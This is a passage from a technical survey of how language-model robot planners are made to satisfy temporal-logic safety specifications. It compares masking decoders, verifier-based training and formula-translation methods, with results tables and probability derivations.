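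The main measure is the "safety rate", the percentage of plans that satisfy the full specification, meaning the task and its rules. It measures obedience to the command, so a drone that skips the yellow room counts as unsafe even if it harms nobody, while flying dangerously close to a person counts as unsafe only if the specification forbids it. A robot may also fail to carry out a plan that satisfies the specification. Xu and colleagues let a robot arm execute only plans that their verifier had accepted, and with their best planner the arm still failed on 5 of 19 because it placed blocks imprecisely or the stack went beyond its reach.

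The completion rate is the share of plans that complete the navigation or block-moving task, whether or not they break a rule. Execution time is the average number of simulation steps the robot needs, counting only safe plans. Planning time is in seconds.

| Method | Drone: safety | Drone: completion | Drone: execution | Drone: planning | Arm: safety | Arm: completion | Arm: execution | Arm: planning |
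|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 78.2% | 725.4 | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 66.0% | 877.5 | 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 91.8% | 771.5 | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 86.2% | 819.7 | 52.3 s |
| Brute-force search | 84.6% | 84.6% | 762.3 | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 74.0% | 930.0 | 138.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 100.0% | 581.9 | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 99.4% | 805.2 | 7.6 s |

GPT-4 usually completes the task but also usually breaks a rule. The brute-force search goes through the automaton until it finds an accepted sequence, so it fails only when it hits the 300-second time limit. It doesn't take the layout into account, so its plans are slow to carry out. SELP does best on every measure except planning time, where plain GPT-4 is faster.

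*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark of language models that direct a humanoid robot, objects that SELP needs a formal specification for each task and that its tests cover only short tasks in simulation. The first objection seems a little unfair, since SELP's translator writes the specification, though it can write the wrong one. The second is mostly right, since the drone's plan above has eight steps and Wu and colleagues give no measurements from their flights with a real drone.

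### How much of this is the mask?

The planning times of 6.4 seconds for SELP and 28.1 seconds for Safety Chip don't isolate the effect of masking actions instead of asking the model again, because the two systems use models that differ in size, training and where they run. SELP runs a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, while Safety Chip makes repeated calls to GPT-4.

A rough correction is to compare each system's time with that of its own model working without an automaton. In both domains, Safety Chip takes about 12.8 times as long as a single GPT-4 plan, and SELP takes about 2.2 times as long as its own planner without the mask. This still favours masking by a wide margin, but part of Safety Chip's factor comes from requesting each step separately, which it would do even if no action ever failed. Wu and colleagues don't report results for GPT-4 with a mask, which would be the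 obvious control.

The ablation is a cleaner test because it keeps the same model and removes one part of SELP at a time. Together with the results for plain Llama2-7b, it covers all four combinations of the two parts.

| Llama2-7b with | Drone: safety | Drone: completion | Drone: planning | Arm: safety | Arm: completion | Arm: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 5.2% | 41.8% | 1.2 s | 3.0% | 19.0% | 3.3 s |
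| mask only | 77.8% | 84.6% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 87.0% | 11.9 s |
| fine-tuning only | 80.8% | 95.4% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 88.4% | 3.5 s |
| both | 95.2% | 100.0% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 99.4% | 7.6 s |

(The first row is slightly less comparable than the others, because the plain model may have had a different prompt.)

The strongest evidence for masking in the SELP experiments is that it removes three quarters of the safety failures for the trained drone planner and almost four fifths for the arm, while adding about four seconds per plan. Safety rises from 80.8 to 95.2 percent for the drone and from 69.6 to 93.6 percent for the arm. The drone's planning time rises from 2.9 to 6.4 seconds.

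The second row is more surprising because the mask alone brings Llama2-7b, which almost never produces a compliant plan by itself, to about the level of Safety Chip with GPT-4. But the untrained model still leaves 15.4 percent of the drone tasks unfinished. The mask doesn't stop a weak planner from wandering among permitted rooms until time runs out. The untrained model's safe drone plans are also slow, averaging 968.0 steps. Training improves the plans and leaves the mask fewer forbidden actions to remove, and planning time falls from 10.1 to 6.4 seconds.

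Fine-tuning in the other domain also helps. A planner fine-tuned only on the arm tasks reached 86.6 percent safety on the drone tasks under the mask, compared with 77.8 percent for the planner with no fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns something general about temporal rules. But it might have learned only simpler things, such as the format of a plan and when to stop, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

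Execution time is harder to interpret. The trained drone planner's safe plans average 541.0 steps without the mask and 581.9 with it. Wu and colleagues attribute this 7.6 percent increase to the way the mask reshapes the model's probabilities. They may be right, but the averages cover only safe plans, which means 404 tasks without the mask and 476 with it, so the increase could also come from the added tasks. If the mask left the first 404 plans unchanged and made 72 more safe, those 72 would have to average about 811 steps to produce the whole difference. That could happen if the tasks on which the unmasked planner fails are also the ones that need long routes. For the arm, the average falls slightly with the mask, from 816.9 to 805.2. Determining whether the mask slows the robot would require comparing the two planners on tasks that both solve safely.

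### Why safety stays below 100 percent

A plan satisfies the formula if the decoder admits only actions that can still lead to acceptance and the plan ends in an accepting state. Yet 24 of SELP's 500 drone plans and 32 of its 500 arm plans count as unsafe. Wu and colleagues mention such failures as a limitation and suggest generating a new plan when one occurs, but don't say what caused them.

In all 24 of SELP's drone failures, the finished plan visited every required room but broke a rule. None were timeouts, because a run that exceeds the time limit counts as neither safe nor complete, and the tables show that SELP completed every drone task. For the arm, at most three of the 32 failures can be timeouts.

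The most likely cause of the remaining violations is a wrong formula. If the translator misreads the command, the decoder enforces something the user didn't ask for. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Since a safe plan is also a complete one, subtracting the safety rate from the completion rate gives the share of plans that completed the task but broke a rule. With the mask, this share is between 3.6 and 6.8 percent, whether the planner was trained on the same domain, on the other one or not at all. Without the mask, it is 14.6 percent for the drone and 18.8 percent for the arm. The share with the mask changes little when the planner changes, which suggests that the cause is outside the planner, possibly in the translator, which is the same throughout.

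It is less clear whether the translator makes enough mistakes to explain the failed plans. It got 98.0 percent of the drone formulas and 95.2 percent of the arm formulas right, while 4.8 percent of drone plans failed. If the accuracy figures refer to whole tasks, mistranslation explains at most 2.0 percentage points of those drone failures. If they refer to single rules, a drone task with three rules would be translated correctly only 94 percent of the time, which would be enough error to explain all of them.

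The brute-force search's safety and completion rates are identical in both domains, so every plan it finished obeyed the command. If it had searched the automata built from SELP's translated formulas, some of the mistranslations should have produced finished but unsafe plans. Either the search used the correct formulas from the dataset or translation isn't the main problem, and Wu and colleagues don't say which formulas it used.

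Another possible cause is how the plan ends. The algorithm tests actions, but its description includes no test of the model's decision to stop. Rule 5 requires one more move after the black room, so a drone that visits that room last and stops there breaks the rule even though it has visited everything. If SELP lets the model write its end marker at that point, some plans will end one step too early.

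The missing world model could also cause failures, since the robot may be unable to follow the path that the test finds. It probably causes few here, because the drone can apparently fly from any room to any other, and a plan that got stuck this way would more often stay unfinished than finish and break a rule.

### Can training replace the mask?

SELP's mask needs a formula for every command, a program inside the decoder and access to the model's probabilities. A planner trained to follow the specification would need none of these when it plans. In SELP's ablation, planners trained only to imitate compliant plans still broke the specification in 19.2 percent of drone tasks and 30.4 percent of arm tasks. But imitation is a weak form of training for this purpose, because the model is shown only correct plans and gets no feedback on errors in its own.

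*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a second training stage in which a formal verifier scores the model's own plans. It used four classic planning domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects with a two-handed robot, and tightening nuts with spanners. All tasks were written in PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners, and came with safety constraints, such as an order in which to stack the blocks. The model first imitated verified plans. Then it wrote several plans for each training problem, the verifier scored each one, and training made plans that beat their group's average more probable.

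The scores depend on how a plan fails. Unreadable output gets the lowest reward, followed by plans that break a safety constraint, plans that break an action's precondition, safe plans that miss the goal, and finally successful plans. Each kind of failure k in the middle has its own interval from r⁻ to r⁺, and the plan's position in the interval depends on its progress ρ:

$$r = r_k^- + (r_k^+ - r_k^-)\,\rho .$$

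When a plan breaks a constraint or precondition, ρ is the step at which it first goes wrong divided by the length of a known correct plan, so plans that stay valid longer score higher. Fan and colleagues divide by the length of the correct plan because a model could otherwise raise its score by writing shorter plans. The intervals don't overlap, so an unsafe plan can't outscore a safe one that only misses the goal, however far it gets before failing.

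After this training, the largest of their three models, with 14 billion parameters, broke a safety constraint in 0 to 2 percent of test problems, depending on the domain. The 8-billion-parameter model did so in 0 to 4 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter model in 4 percent of problems in the only domain they report for it. These rates are low, but each domain has just 50 test problems. A single bad plan adds 2 percentage points, and a model with no violations in 50 problems could still have a true violation rate of nearly 6 percent.

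The rates also depend on how the user phrases the problem. The 14-billion-parameter model had trained only on PDDL. When Fan and colleagues gave it the same problems in ordinary English, safety violations rose from 0.5 to 4.0 percent on average and success fell from 95.5 to 84.0 percent. Wording can also cause errors in a system with a mask, because the translator may turn the request into the wrong formula. But once the formula is right, the mask enforces it regardless of phrasing.

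*SLoSa*, from an overlapping team, uses the same two stages on the same four domains but focuses more on the training problems. Xu and colleagues keep a constrained problem only if the ordinary plan violates the constraint and a verified alternative exists. They tested this filter on a 4-billion-parameter model trained only through the imitation stage. When the model learned from plans without constraints, 80.0 percent of its plans that reached the goal broke a safety rule. The share was 5.4 percent when constraints altered the ordinary solution in only half of the training problems, and 0.8 percent with the filter. Training can evidently teach a small model to change its plan in response to a rule in the prompt.

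After both stages, the three *SLoSa* models broke safety constraints in 0.5, 0 and 0 percent of 200 test problems. These rates cover only plans that a robot could execute, so they may not be as close to a mask's as they look. The verifier checks preconditions first, and 25.0, 18.0 and 22.0 percent of the models' plans failed that check. A plan that tries to pick up a block from under another one counts as a precondition violation and never reaches the safety check, even if it would also have stacked the blocks in a forbidden order. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about their untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which had a violation rate of only 2 percent because most of its plans failed before the safety check.

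The two teams also disagree on which failure is worse. Fan and colleagues penalize broken safety constraints more than broken preconditions, because the constraints are explicit rules of the domain and a misused action doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe state. Xu and colleagues penalize broken preconditions more, because a plan that can't run doesn't produce a full trajectory to judge. The later *SLoSa* models have more trouble with preconditions than the earlier ones, but the teams also changed the test problems and the training data, so the reward order may have nothing to do with the difference.

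Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, put the automaton itself into the training. They worked with small models that generate the moves of an agent in a grid world, where it should reach a goal without stepping on a bomb. They replaced the automaton with a differentiable approximation that estimates how probable it is that the model's output satisfies the formula. The training loss then mixes this estimate with the usual imitation loss:

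$$L = \alpha L_\varphi + (1-\alpha) L_D, \qquad L_\varphi = -\log \hat P(\text{formula satisfied}).$$

The results differed greatly between the two types of model. The Decision Transformer went from never satisfying the formula to always satisfying it, but only when the weight α reached 0.8. At 0.4 and below nothing changed, and at 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached the goal. The Trajectory Transformer improved only from 35.3 to 49.9 percent on "never step on a bomb", and from 1.8 to 4.7 percent on the rule that also required reaching the goal. Ansarifard and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. They leave constrained decoding, which would have prevented the agent from stepping on bombs, to future work.

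Newer and larger general-purpose models might make the special training unnecessary. Xu and colleagues argue against this, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved only 26.5 and 31.0 percent of their test problems when prompted directly. But the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and most of the failures were broken preconditions, which are easy to miss without working through the states. Fan and colleagues gave the older GPT-5.2 48 deliberately large problems in each of two of the same domains, and it solved all 96, taking about 102 seconds each. They don't say whether those problems included safety constraints. Still, the low scores in *SLoSa* are probably due more to the lack of written reasoning than to limits on what current models can plan.

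*SafeInferCom* reports that models that reason at length sometimes reach a valid plan and then replace it with an invalid one. It therefore pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively" and has it write down its current plan in a side branch, so that a verifier can check the plan before it is lost. A mask like SELP's acts only on the lines of the final plan, so it would keep that plan within the rules but could not recover a better one that the model had discarded while reasoning.

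Training does not guarantee a correct plan, and both verifier-trained systems keep a check for deployment. Fan and colleagues return the verifier's errors to their 14-billion-parameter model and ask it for a new plan. This raised success from 95.5 to 97.5 percent, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. Before training, the same model reached only 25.0 percent with the same feedback and averaged 4.13 attempts. In *SLoSa*, up to three rounds of repair raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success from 74.0 to 77.5 percent. The robot never executes a rejected plan, so the remaining 22.5 percent of problems end without a plan.

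Training thus reduces the time the check takes, as it did for SELP's mask, with which the trained planner was faster than the untrained one. It also makes small models good enough to run on the robot itself. The *SLoSa* models take a median of 16 to 22 seconds per plan on a Jetson Orin, a compact computer for robots, and draw 18 to 26 watts. Neither team tried a mask on its trained planners. An automaton that included each action's preconditions could block the errors that cause most of their remaining failures, although it would have to track the position of every block, car or spanner.

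## Whether the formula says what the user meant

Masking and rejection both enforce a mistranslated formula as strictly as a correct one, so faithfulness to intent depends on the translation.

### One command, two formulas

The command "if you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B" can be translated as a rule about A, G(A → X B), which says that whenever the drone is at A, it must be at B one step later. This formula also allows the drone to skip A altogether. But a translator can also read the command as an order to visit both places, F(A & F B), which requires the drone to go to A at some point and to B after that. The second formula omits both the condition and the requirement that the drone reach B in the next step.

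| Plan | Rule about A | Order to visit both |
|---|---|---|
| C, D | accepted | rejected |
| A, B | accepted | accepted |
| A, C, B | rejected | accepted |

Suppose the user meant the rule and the translator wrote the order. After "C, D", the mask blocks the end marker until the drone has made an unnecessary trip to A and then B. It also allows a stop at C between A and B, which the user ruled out. Whole-plan rejection with the same formula makes the same two mistakes, because it rejects "C, D" and accepts "A, C, B".

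The planner's prompt usually includes the English command, so the planner may interpret the command correctly even when the automaton encodes the wrong meaning. Wu and colleagues suggest generating a new plan when SELP fails, but that won't help here unless the system also redoes the translation, because any new plan would have to satisfy the same wrong formula.

### How SELP votes on a formula

SELP tries to avoid such errors by translating each command many times. Its translator is CodeLlama2-7b, a small open model for program code, which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas. As in Safety Chip, letters stand in for the place names during translation. SELP chooses the formula by what Wu and colleagues call an equivalence vote:

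1. A language model explains the command and paraphrases it 20 times, so that the order of events becomes explicit.
2. The translator writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase, 200 in all.
3. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, groups the formulas that are logically equivalent, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy them.
4. SELP uses a formula from the largest group.

Grouping equivalent formulas matters because the same rule can be written in many ways. For example, "always not in the lab" and "not eventually in the lab" mean the same thing, so their votes should count together.

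Wu and colleagues illustrate the vote with a version of the command above. One paraphrase turns it into a list of places to visit in order, which leads to F(A & F B). Others keep the condition and lead to G(A → X B) & G(A → F !A), which wins. The second clause, G(A → F !A), requires the drone to eventually leave A. If A and B are separate rooms, this clause is redundant, because a drone that has reached B has already left A. But Spot has no information that the rooms are separate, so it would put the formulas with and without the clause into different groups, and votes for the correct reading could be split between them. Adding the constraint that the rooms don't overlap would fix this.

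Wu and colleagues measured the effect of voting on four datasets. They compared SELP with Lang2LTL, an earlier translator for robot commands, which they retrained using the same CodeLlama2-7b model.

| Dataset | Lang2LTL | SELP without voting | SELP with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM | 94.0% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World | 88.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| DroneNav | 10.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| TabletopManip | not reported | 87.4% | 95.2% |

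Voting removes a little over half of the errors on OSM and Cleanup World, whose commands came from crowdworkers. It removes 83 percent on DroneNav and 62 percent on TabletopManip, where a grammar and GPT-4 produced the commands. The lack of voting can't explain Lang2LTL's sharp drop on DroneNav, because SELP gets 88.4 percent there without voting. The likelier reason is that SELP's translator had trained on commands produced in nearly the same way as the test commands.

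### Does voting make a mediocre translator reliable?

Wu and colleagues argue that a translator with over 50 percent accuracy can give high confidence through majority voting. For independent votes between two candidate formulas, this is correct. If each of five votes is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

Voting strengthens whichever reading is already ahead. It raises an accuracy of 60 percent to about 68 percent and lowers an accuracy of 40 percent to about 32 percent. With 200 independent votes, 60 percent would become more than 99 percent, and 40 percent would become less than 1 percent.

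SELP's 200 votes aren't independent, though. If a paraphrase misstates the rule as a list of places to visit, all ten formulas made from it will probably contain the mistake. In the extreme case where the ten always agree, SELP has only 20 votes, and if each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 81 percent of the time (counting half of the ties as wins). The 20 paraphrases aren't independent of one another either. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes another translator, objects that a system built on a single model has no outside check on that model's blind spots from training.

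Adding other models to the vote may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistake. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave several models the same written requirements. For one requirement, formulas from different models often had the if-then operator pointing the wrong way. A similar mistake in the washing task would be to read "be in the lab only if you have washed" as "if you have washed, be in the lab".

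The correct formula also doesn't need 50 percent of the votes. SELP picks the largest group, so the correct formula can win with 40 percent if the wrong ones are scattered. The result depends on the translator's accuracy on each command, which an average can hide. For example, a translator might get 95 percent of its formulas right on four commands out of five, but only 20 percent right on the fifth, where the rest share one misreading. Its average accuracy is 80 percent. Voting settles the first four commands correctly and the fifth incorrectly, so accuracy stays at 80 percent, but the user who gives the fifth command goes from a one-in-five chance of a correct formula to almost none.

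By this reasoning, most of the errors on DroneNav must have been scattered, since voting removed them. In the 2 percent of commands that are still wrong, a wrong formula presumably won the vote, and drawing more samples would mostly confirm that result.

When a command has two meanings, the vote returns the more common one, whoever is speaking. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a translator that instead keeps a set of candidate formulas with a score for each. SELP discards the vote counts and gives the decoder a single formula, whether the vote was 110 to 90 or 200 to 0.

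### Well-formed and wrong

A translator can also write an invalid formula, such as one with a missing bracket or operator. This problem is much easier to solve. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, A.R. and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write a short Python function from ready-made pieces such as "ltl_and" and "ltl_eventually", and running the function produces the formula. If Python reports an error, the program sends the error message back to the model. Code that runs always produces a well-formed formula.

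With GPT-4o, LTLCodeGen correctly translated 98.9 to 99.9 percent of the commands in three existing datasets. Rabiei and colleagues then gave a real robot 45 tasks and inspected its path to see whether it had done what the user meant. None of the formulas were malformed, and the robot misinterpreted none of the 35 tasks that named their objects. The other ten were vaguer. In one, the user tells the robot that it's Valentine's Day, that the user has no date and that they should watch a romcom. The robot got three of these ten wrong with GPT-4o and all ten wrong with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

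Eliminating syntax errors helped GPT-4o-mini only a little on the 15 tasks about order. An earlier method, in which the model writes the formula directly, produced malformed formulas in 60 percent of these tasks and succeeded in 13 percent. LTLCodeGen produced no malformed formulas and succeeded in 27 percent. Most of the malformed formulas had been replaced by valid but wrong ones, which is arguably worse because the robot carries out a wrong formula instead of stopping.

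Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report an even larger gap for *NeuroNL2LTL*, which translates technical requirements from 13 fields. Of its outputs, 93.7 percent are well-formed, but only 27.8 percent have the right meaning. The system also rejects formulas that no sequence can satisfy and formulas that every sequence satisfies, but 71.6 percent of the wrong translations pass these tests too. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of those by hand and found that 41 had an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as when "(p until q) implies r" replaces "p until (q implies r)".

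Masking can also be applied to the translator, with similar results. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) restricts the translator's output with a grammar and adds relevant examples to its prompt. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10.0 to 92.8 percent, but the share with the right meaning only from 7.1 to 38.5 percent.

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, go further and replace text generation with a classifier small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. The classifier answers questions, such as whether the command forbids a place and which one, by choosing from fixed lists. A program then assembles the answers into a formula. Every formula is well-formed, so any error is an error of meaning. They tested the translator on three sets of commands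 and, for reference, ran two of the newest large models once on each set.

| Test | Schön and colleagues' translator | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with places and objects not known in advance | 80.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Formula shapes absent from the translator's training | 66.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Mine rover with a fixed set of rule types | 95.4% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

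In the first test, the classifier's lists could express 674 of the 678 correct formulas, so in nearly all of its mistakes, the correct formula was available and the classifier chose another. The mine rover results are the most encouraging, but even Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated about 17 of the 599 commands. The rover's tasks include placing an explosive charge and leaving the blast zone before a deadline.

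The second test uses sentences from the broadest of the 2026 benchmarks, which Bayat, Ozay and colleagues present in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 897 distinct formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules and had three language models paraphrase the English, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentence and formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7 percent of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8 percent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more deeply nested and their automata grew, while sentence length mattered much less. When Bayat and colleagues reworded the sentences as commands to a robot among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4 percent correctly.

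Random formulas are stranger than most things a person would ask of a robot, so these figures probably understate accuracy in ordinary use. The references are also imperfect. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3 percent of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about nine points. Language models had written those paraphrases under instructions to preserve the exact meaning. SELP's test commands came from a similar process, so its 98.0 percent measures how often the translator recovers the formula behind a generated sentence, not how often a real user gets what they meant.

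The formal part of the pipeline did much better than the translation. Bayat and colleagues' program found a controller for 97.3 percent of the correctly translated commands that their software could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

### Checking with the user

The user, or someone who speaks for them, is the only independent source on what the command meant. In Safety Chip, a person who knows LTL checks each formula. Most users can't do that, so Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm the sentence before planning starts. A language model adds an explanation, but the user confirms only the rule-based sentence. That seems wise, because a model might explain what the user probably wanted instead of what the formula requires.

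For the drone, a user who read "eventually A holds" would see that A has become compulsory. But plain English often doesn't show which words belong together. Under Quansah and Bonnah's published rules for turning LTL into readable text, F(A & F B) and (F A) & (F B) both become "eventually, A and eventually, B", though only the first fixes the order. Their program presumably adds brackets, which the user then has to read correctly. Misplaced scope was also the most common error in their sample, so a back-translation without brackets could hide the mistakes it should reveal. Bayat and colleagues leave the effect of user confirmation to future work, so it isn't clear how many errors users would catch.

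A program could check the formula without the user by translating in both directions. Schön and colleagues did this to filter training data. Claude Opus 5.5 paraphrased a sentence, a separate call translated the paraphrase back into LTL, and they kept the paraphrase only if the resulting formula was equivalent to the original. Of 7,780 paraphrases, 7,488 passed. This catches careless errors, but a misreading that the model makes in both directions would also pass.

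The other option is to ask the user questions, as the interactive system *ClarifySTL* (2026) does to clarify requirements while translating them. SELP's vote could supply the questions. When two large groups of formulas remain, a program can search for a short plan, such as "C, D", that one group's automaton accepts and the other's rejects. It can then ask whether the drone may skip A, so the user doesn't have to read any logic. If all 200 formulas share the same misreading, there is no such plan to find, but the user could still notice the error in a back-translation.

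A masking decoder needs the result of any of these checks before it plans, because the formula determines which actions it allows. If the user corrects the formula later, the decoder has to start again. A checker that runs after planning can still use human verification and questions, and it can also show the user the plan. A plan such as "Go to A, then C, then B" is easier to judge than a formula. But approving one plan doesn't validate the formula used to check it, which may give a wrong result the next time the robot uses it.

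A checker can also test a finished plan against several candidate formulas. The plan "A, B" satisfies both readings of the command, so the drone can proceed without asking. The plan "C, D" satisfies only one, so the checker should ask which one the user meant. A decoder can do something similar by enforcing both formulas at once, but then the drone has to visit A even if the user meant only the rule, and for some pairs of readings no plan satisfies both.

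## How masking changes which plans the model prefers

Even when the formula is correct, masking can greatly change the model's relative preferences among the plans the automaton accepts, whereas whole-plan rejection preserves them.

### Where the difference comes from

Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes plan x when nothing restricts it, and let Z be the total probability of all the plans the automaton accepts. Whole-plan rejection draws from P until an accepted plan comes up, so it returns an accepted plan x with probability

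$$P_{rej}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z}.$$

Sampling complete plans until the automaton accepts one takes an average of 1/Z drafts, where Z is the probability that a draft is accepted. This multiplies the probability of every accepted plan by the same factor, 1/Z, so a plan that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. *AdapTrack* (2025) makes preserving the model's probability ratios between valid texts the goal of constrained decoding.

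Masking needs only one draft. At each step t it divides the probabilities of the permitted continuations by their sum, Z_t, so a whole plan of n steps ends up with

$$P_{mask}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}.$$

This divisor is smallest for plans that pass through points where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden actions, so masking raises the probability of those plans by the largest factor.

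Suppose a model starts its plan with action A 90 percent of the time and with action B 10 percent of the time. If it then continues freely, the automaton accepts 1 percent of the plans that start with A and 90 percent of those that start with B. The total probability of acceptance is

$$Z = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.099.$$

Whole-plan rejection therefore needs about 10 drafts, and the plan it returns starts with A about 9 percent of the time (0.009/0.099). Masking starts with A 90 percent of the time. Both first actions can still lead to an accepted plan, so the automaton permits both and the mask doesn't change their probabilities. If the second action determines whether the plan is accepted, masking multiplies the probability of accepted plans by 100 after A and by 1.1 after B, while rejection multiplies both by 10.1.

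A decoder could get rejection's distribution in a single pass if it knew, for each prefix, the probability h that the model would go on to finish an accepted plan. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls h the survival probability and derives the exact rule for the next token v from Bayes' theorem:

$$P_{rej}(v \mid \text{prefix}) = P(v \mid \text{prefix}) \cdot \frac{h(\text{prefix} + v)}{h(\text{prefix})}.$$

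For A, this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.099, the same 9 percent. Masking amounts to replacing every nonzero h with 1 and then rescaling, so it treats a continuation that the model would complete correctly once in a million attempts the same as one it would complete correctly every time.

### Rejecting actions and masking tokens

Action-by-action rejection sounds like a smaller version of whole-plan rejection, but without reprompting it gives the same distribution as masking whole actions. Let p(a) be the model's probability for a permitted action a, and Z_t the sum over all permitted actions. The planner can draw a on the first attempt, or fail once and draw it on the second, and so on:

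$$p(a) + (1-Z_t)\,p(a) + (1-Z_t)^2\,p(a) + \dots = \frac{p(a)}{Z_t}.$$

That is the masked probability. The argument requires every draw to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover Safety Chip, where each explanation changes the prompt.

The two kinds of rejection can also require different amounts of sampling. In the example, if the second action decides whether the plan passes, a planner that must keep A needs 100 draws on average to find a permitted second action, whereas whole-plan rejection discards A and starts again.

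| Method | Plans that start with A | Actions drawn per accepted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Masking whole actions | 90% | 2 |
| Action-by-action rejection | 90% | about 91 |
| Whole-plan rejection | 9% | about 20 |

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes methods for constraining a model's output as one algorithm with different amounts of backtracking. Ordinary constrained decoding goes back only to the point just before an error, while other methods return to the beginning of the text. The paper's proposed method goes back a random distance, most likely to a recent point where the model was undecided.

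Masking single tokens produces yet another distribution. Suppose the model is choosing a destination and gives "red_room" a probability of 0.5, "red_box" 0.1 and "blue" 0.4, and the automaton forbids "red_room". A mask over whole actions leaves 0.1 and 0.4, so the model picks "red_box" 20 percent of the time. With a token mask, if the tokenizer splits the first two names after "red", the token "red" has a probability of 0.6 and remains permitted because "red_box" starts with it. Once the model has written "red", the mask removes "_room" and leaves only "_box". The robot therefore goes to the red box 60 percent of the time, although the model gave it the lowest probability of the three destinations. Drawing whole names and rejecting the forbidden one would avoid this, as would a tokenizer that treats each name as one token.

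*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trap in program code. A model was going to call a function named "isPalindrome" and define it further down, but the decoder's type checker didn't support calls to functions defined later in the file. The checker allowed the first token, "is", because the built-in function "isNaN" also starts that way, and then forced the model to finish the name as "isNaN". The program was valid but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself after the forced name until it ran out of time or tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports a related loss of accuracy when a grammar's units don't line up with the model's tokens.

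### Grammar-aligned decoding

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalized the problem for texts that must follow a grammar. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produces about 90 percent of the time when unconstrained. Then they imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with 1. Under masking, only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1. The model starts with 0 or 1 about equally often, and after a 0 the grammar permits only zeros.

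They call h "expected future grammaticality". Computing it exactly is impractical because the model computes each token's probability from all the earlier tokens, so a program would have to run the model on every possible continuation. Their algorithm, ASAp, learns h from its own samples. It begins as ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of h for that sample's prefixes, based on how much probability the mask removed at each step.

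In the example with A and B, the first draw starts with A 90 percent of the time. If it does, the mask removes 99 percent of the probability the model assigned to the next step, so ASAp lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01. The estimate for B is still 1, so the next draw starts with A with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8 percent. Once ASAp has also sampled B and lowered its estimate for B to 0.9, the probability of starting with A settles at 9 percent.

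With only two branches, two samples are enough. On real tasks, Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved by the end. Getting closer to the model's distribution had mixed effects on correctness. ASAp found correct programs 38 percent more often than masking on bit-manipulation problems, but 73 percent less often on string problems. On one problem, ASAp was right 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, where masking happened to be biased towards the most likely outcome, ASAp was right 69 times and masking 363 times.

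ASAp as it stands is poorly suited to a robot planner, because its first sample is no better than masking's and a robot usually needs only one plan per command. The later *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exact distribution of whole-plan rejection but records invalid continuations so that they are never drawn again. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a sample to bring its distribution closer to the right one.

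In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) did the learning before the first request. They had a model write 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar, marked each as valid or invalid, and trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the state of the grammar checker and the next token. The decoder multiplies the masked probabilities by this prediction. On 12 of 14 small grammars, this came closer than masking to the model's true constrained distribution, and it took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. ASAp, which they stopped after 100 samples, took 16.6 seconds and was further from the target than masking on 11 of the 14. They measured only closeness and speed, so it isn't clear whether the outputs were better answers. The training also has to be repeated for each grammar, so the method would suit a site with fixed rules better than a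 robot that gets a new formula with every command.

### Building lookahead from the automaton

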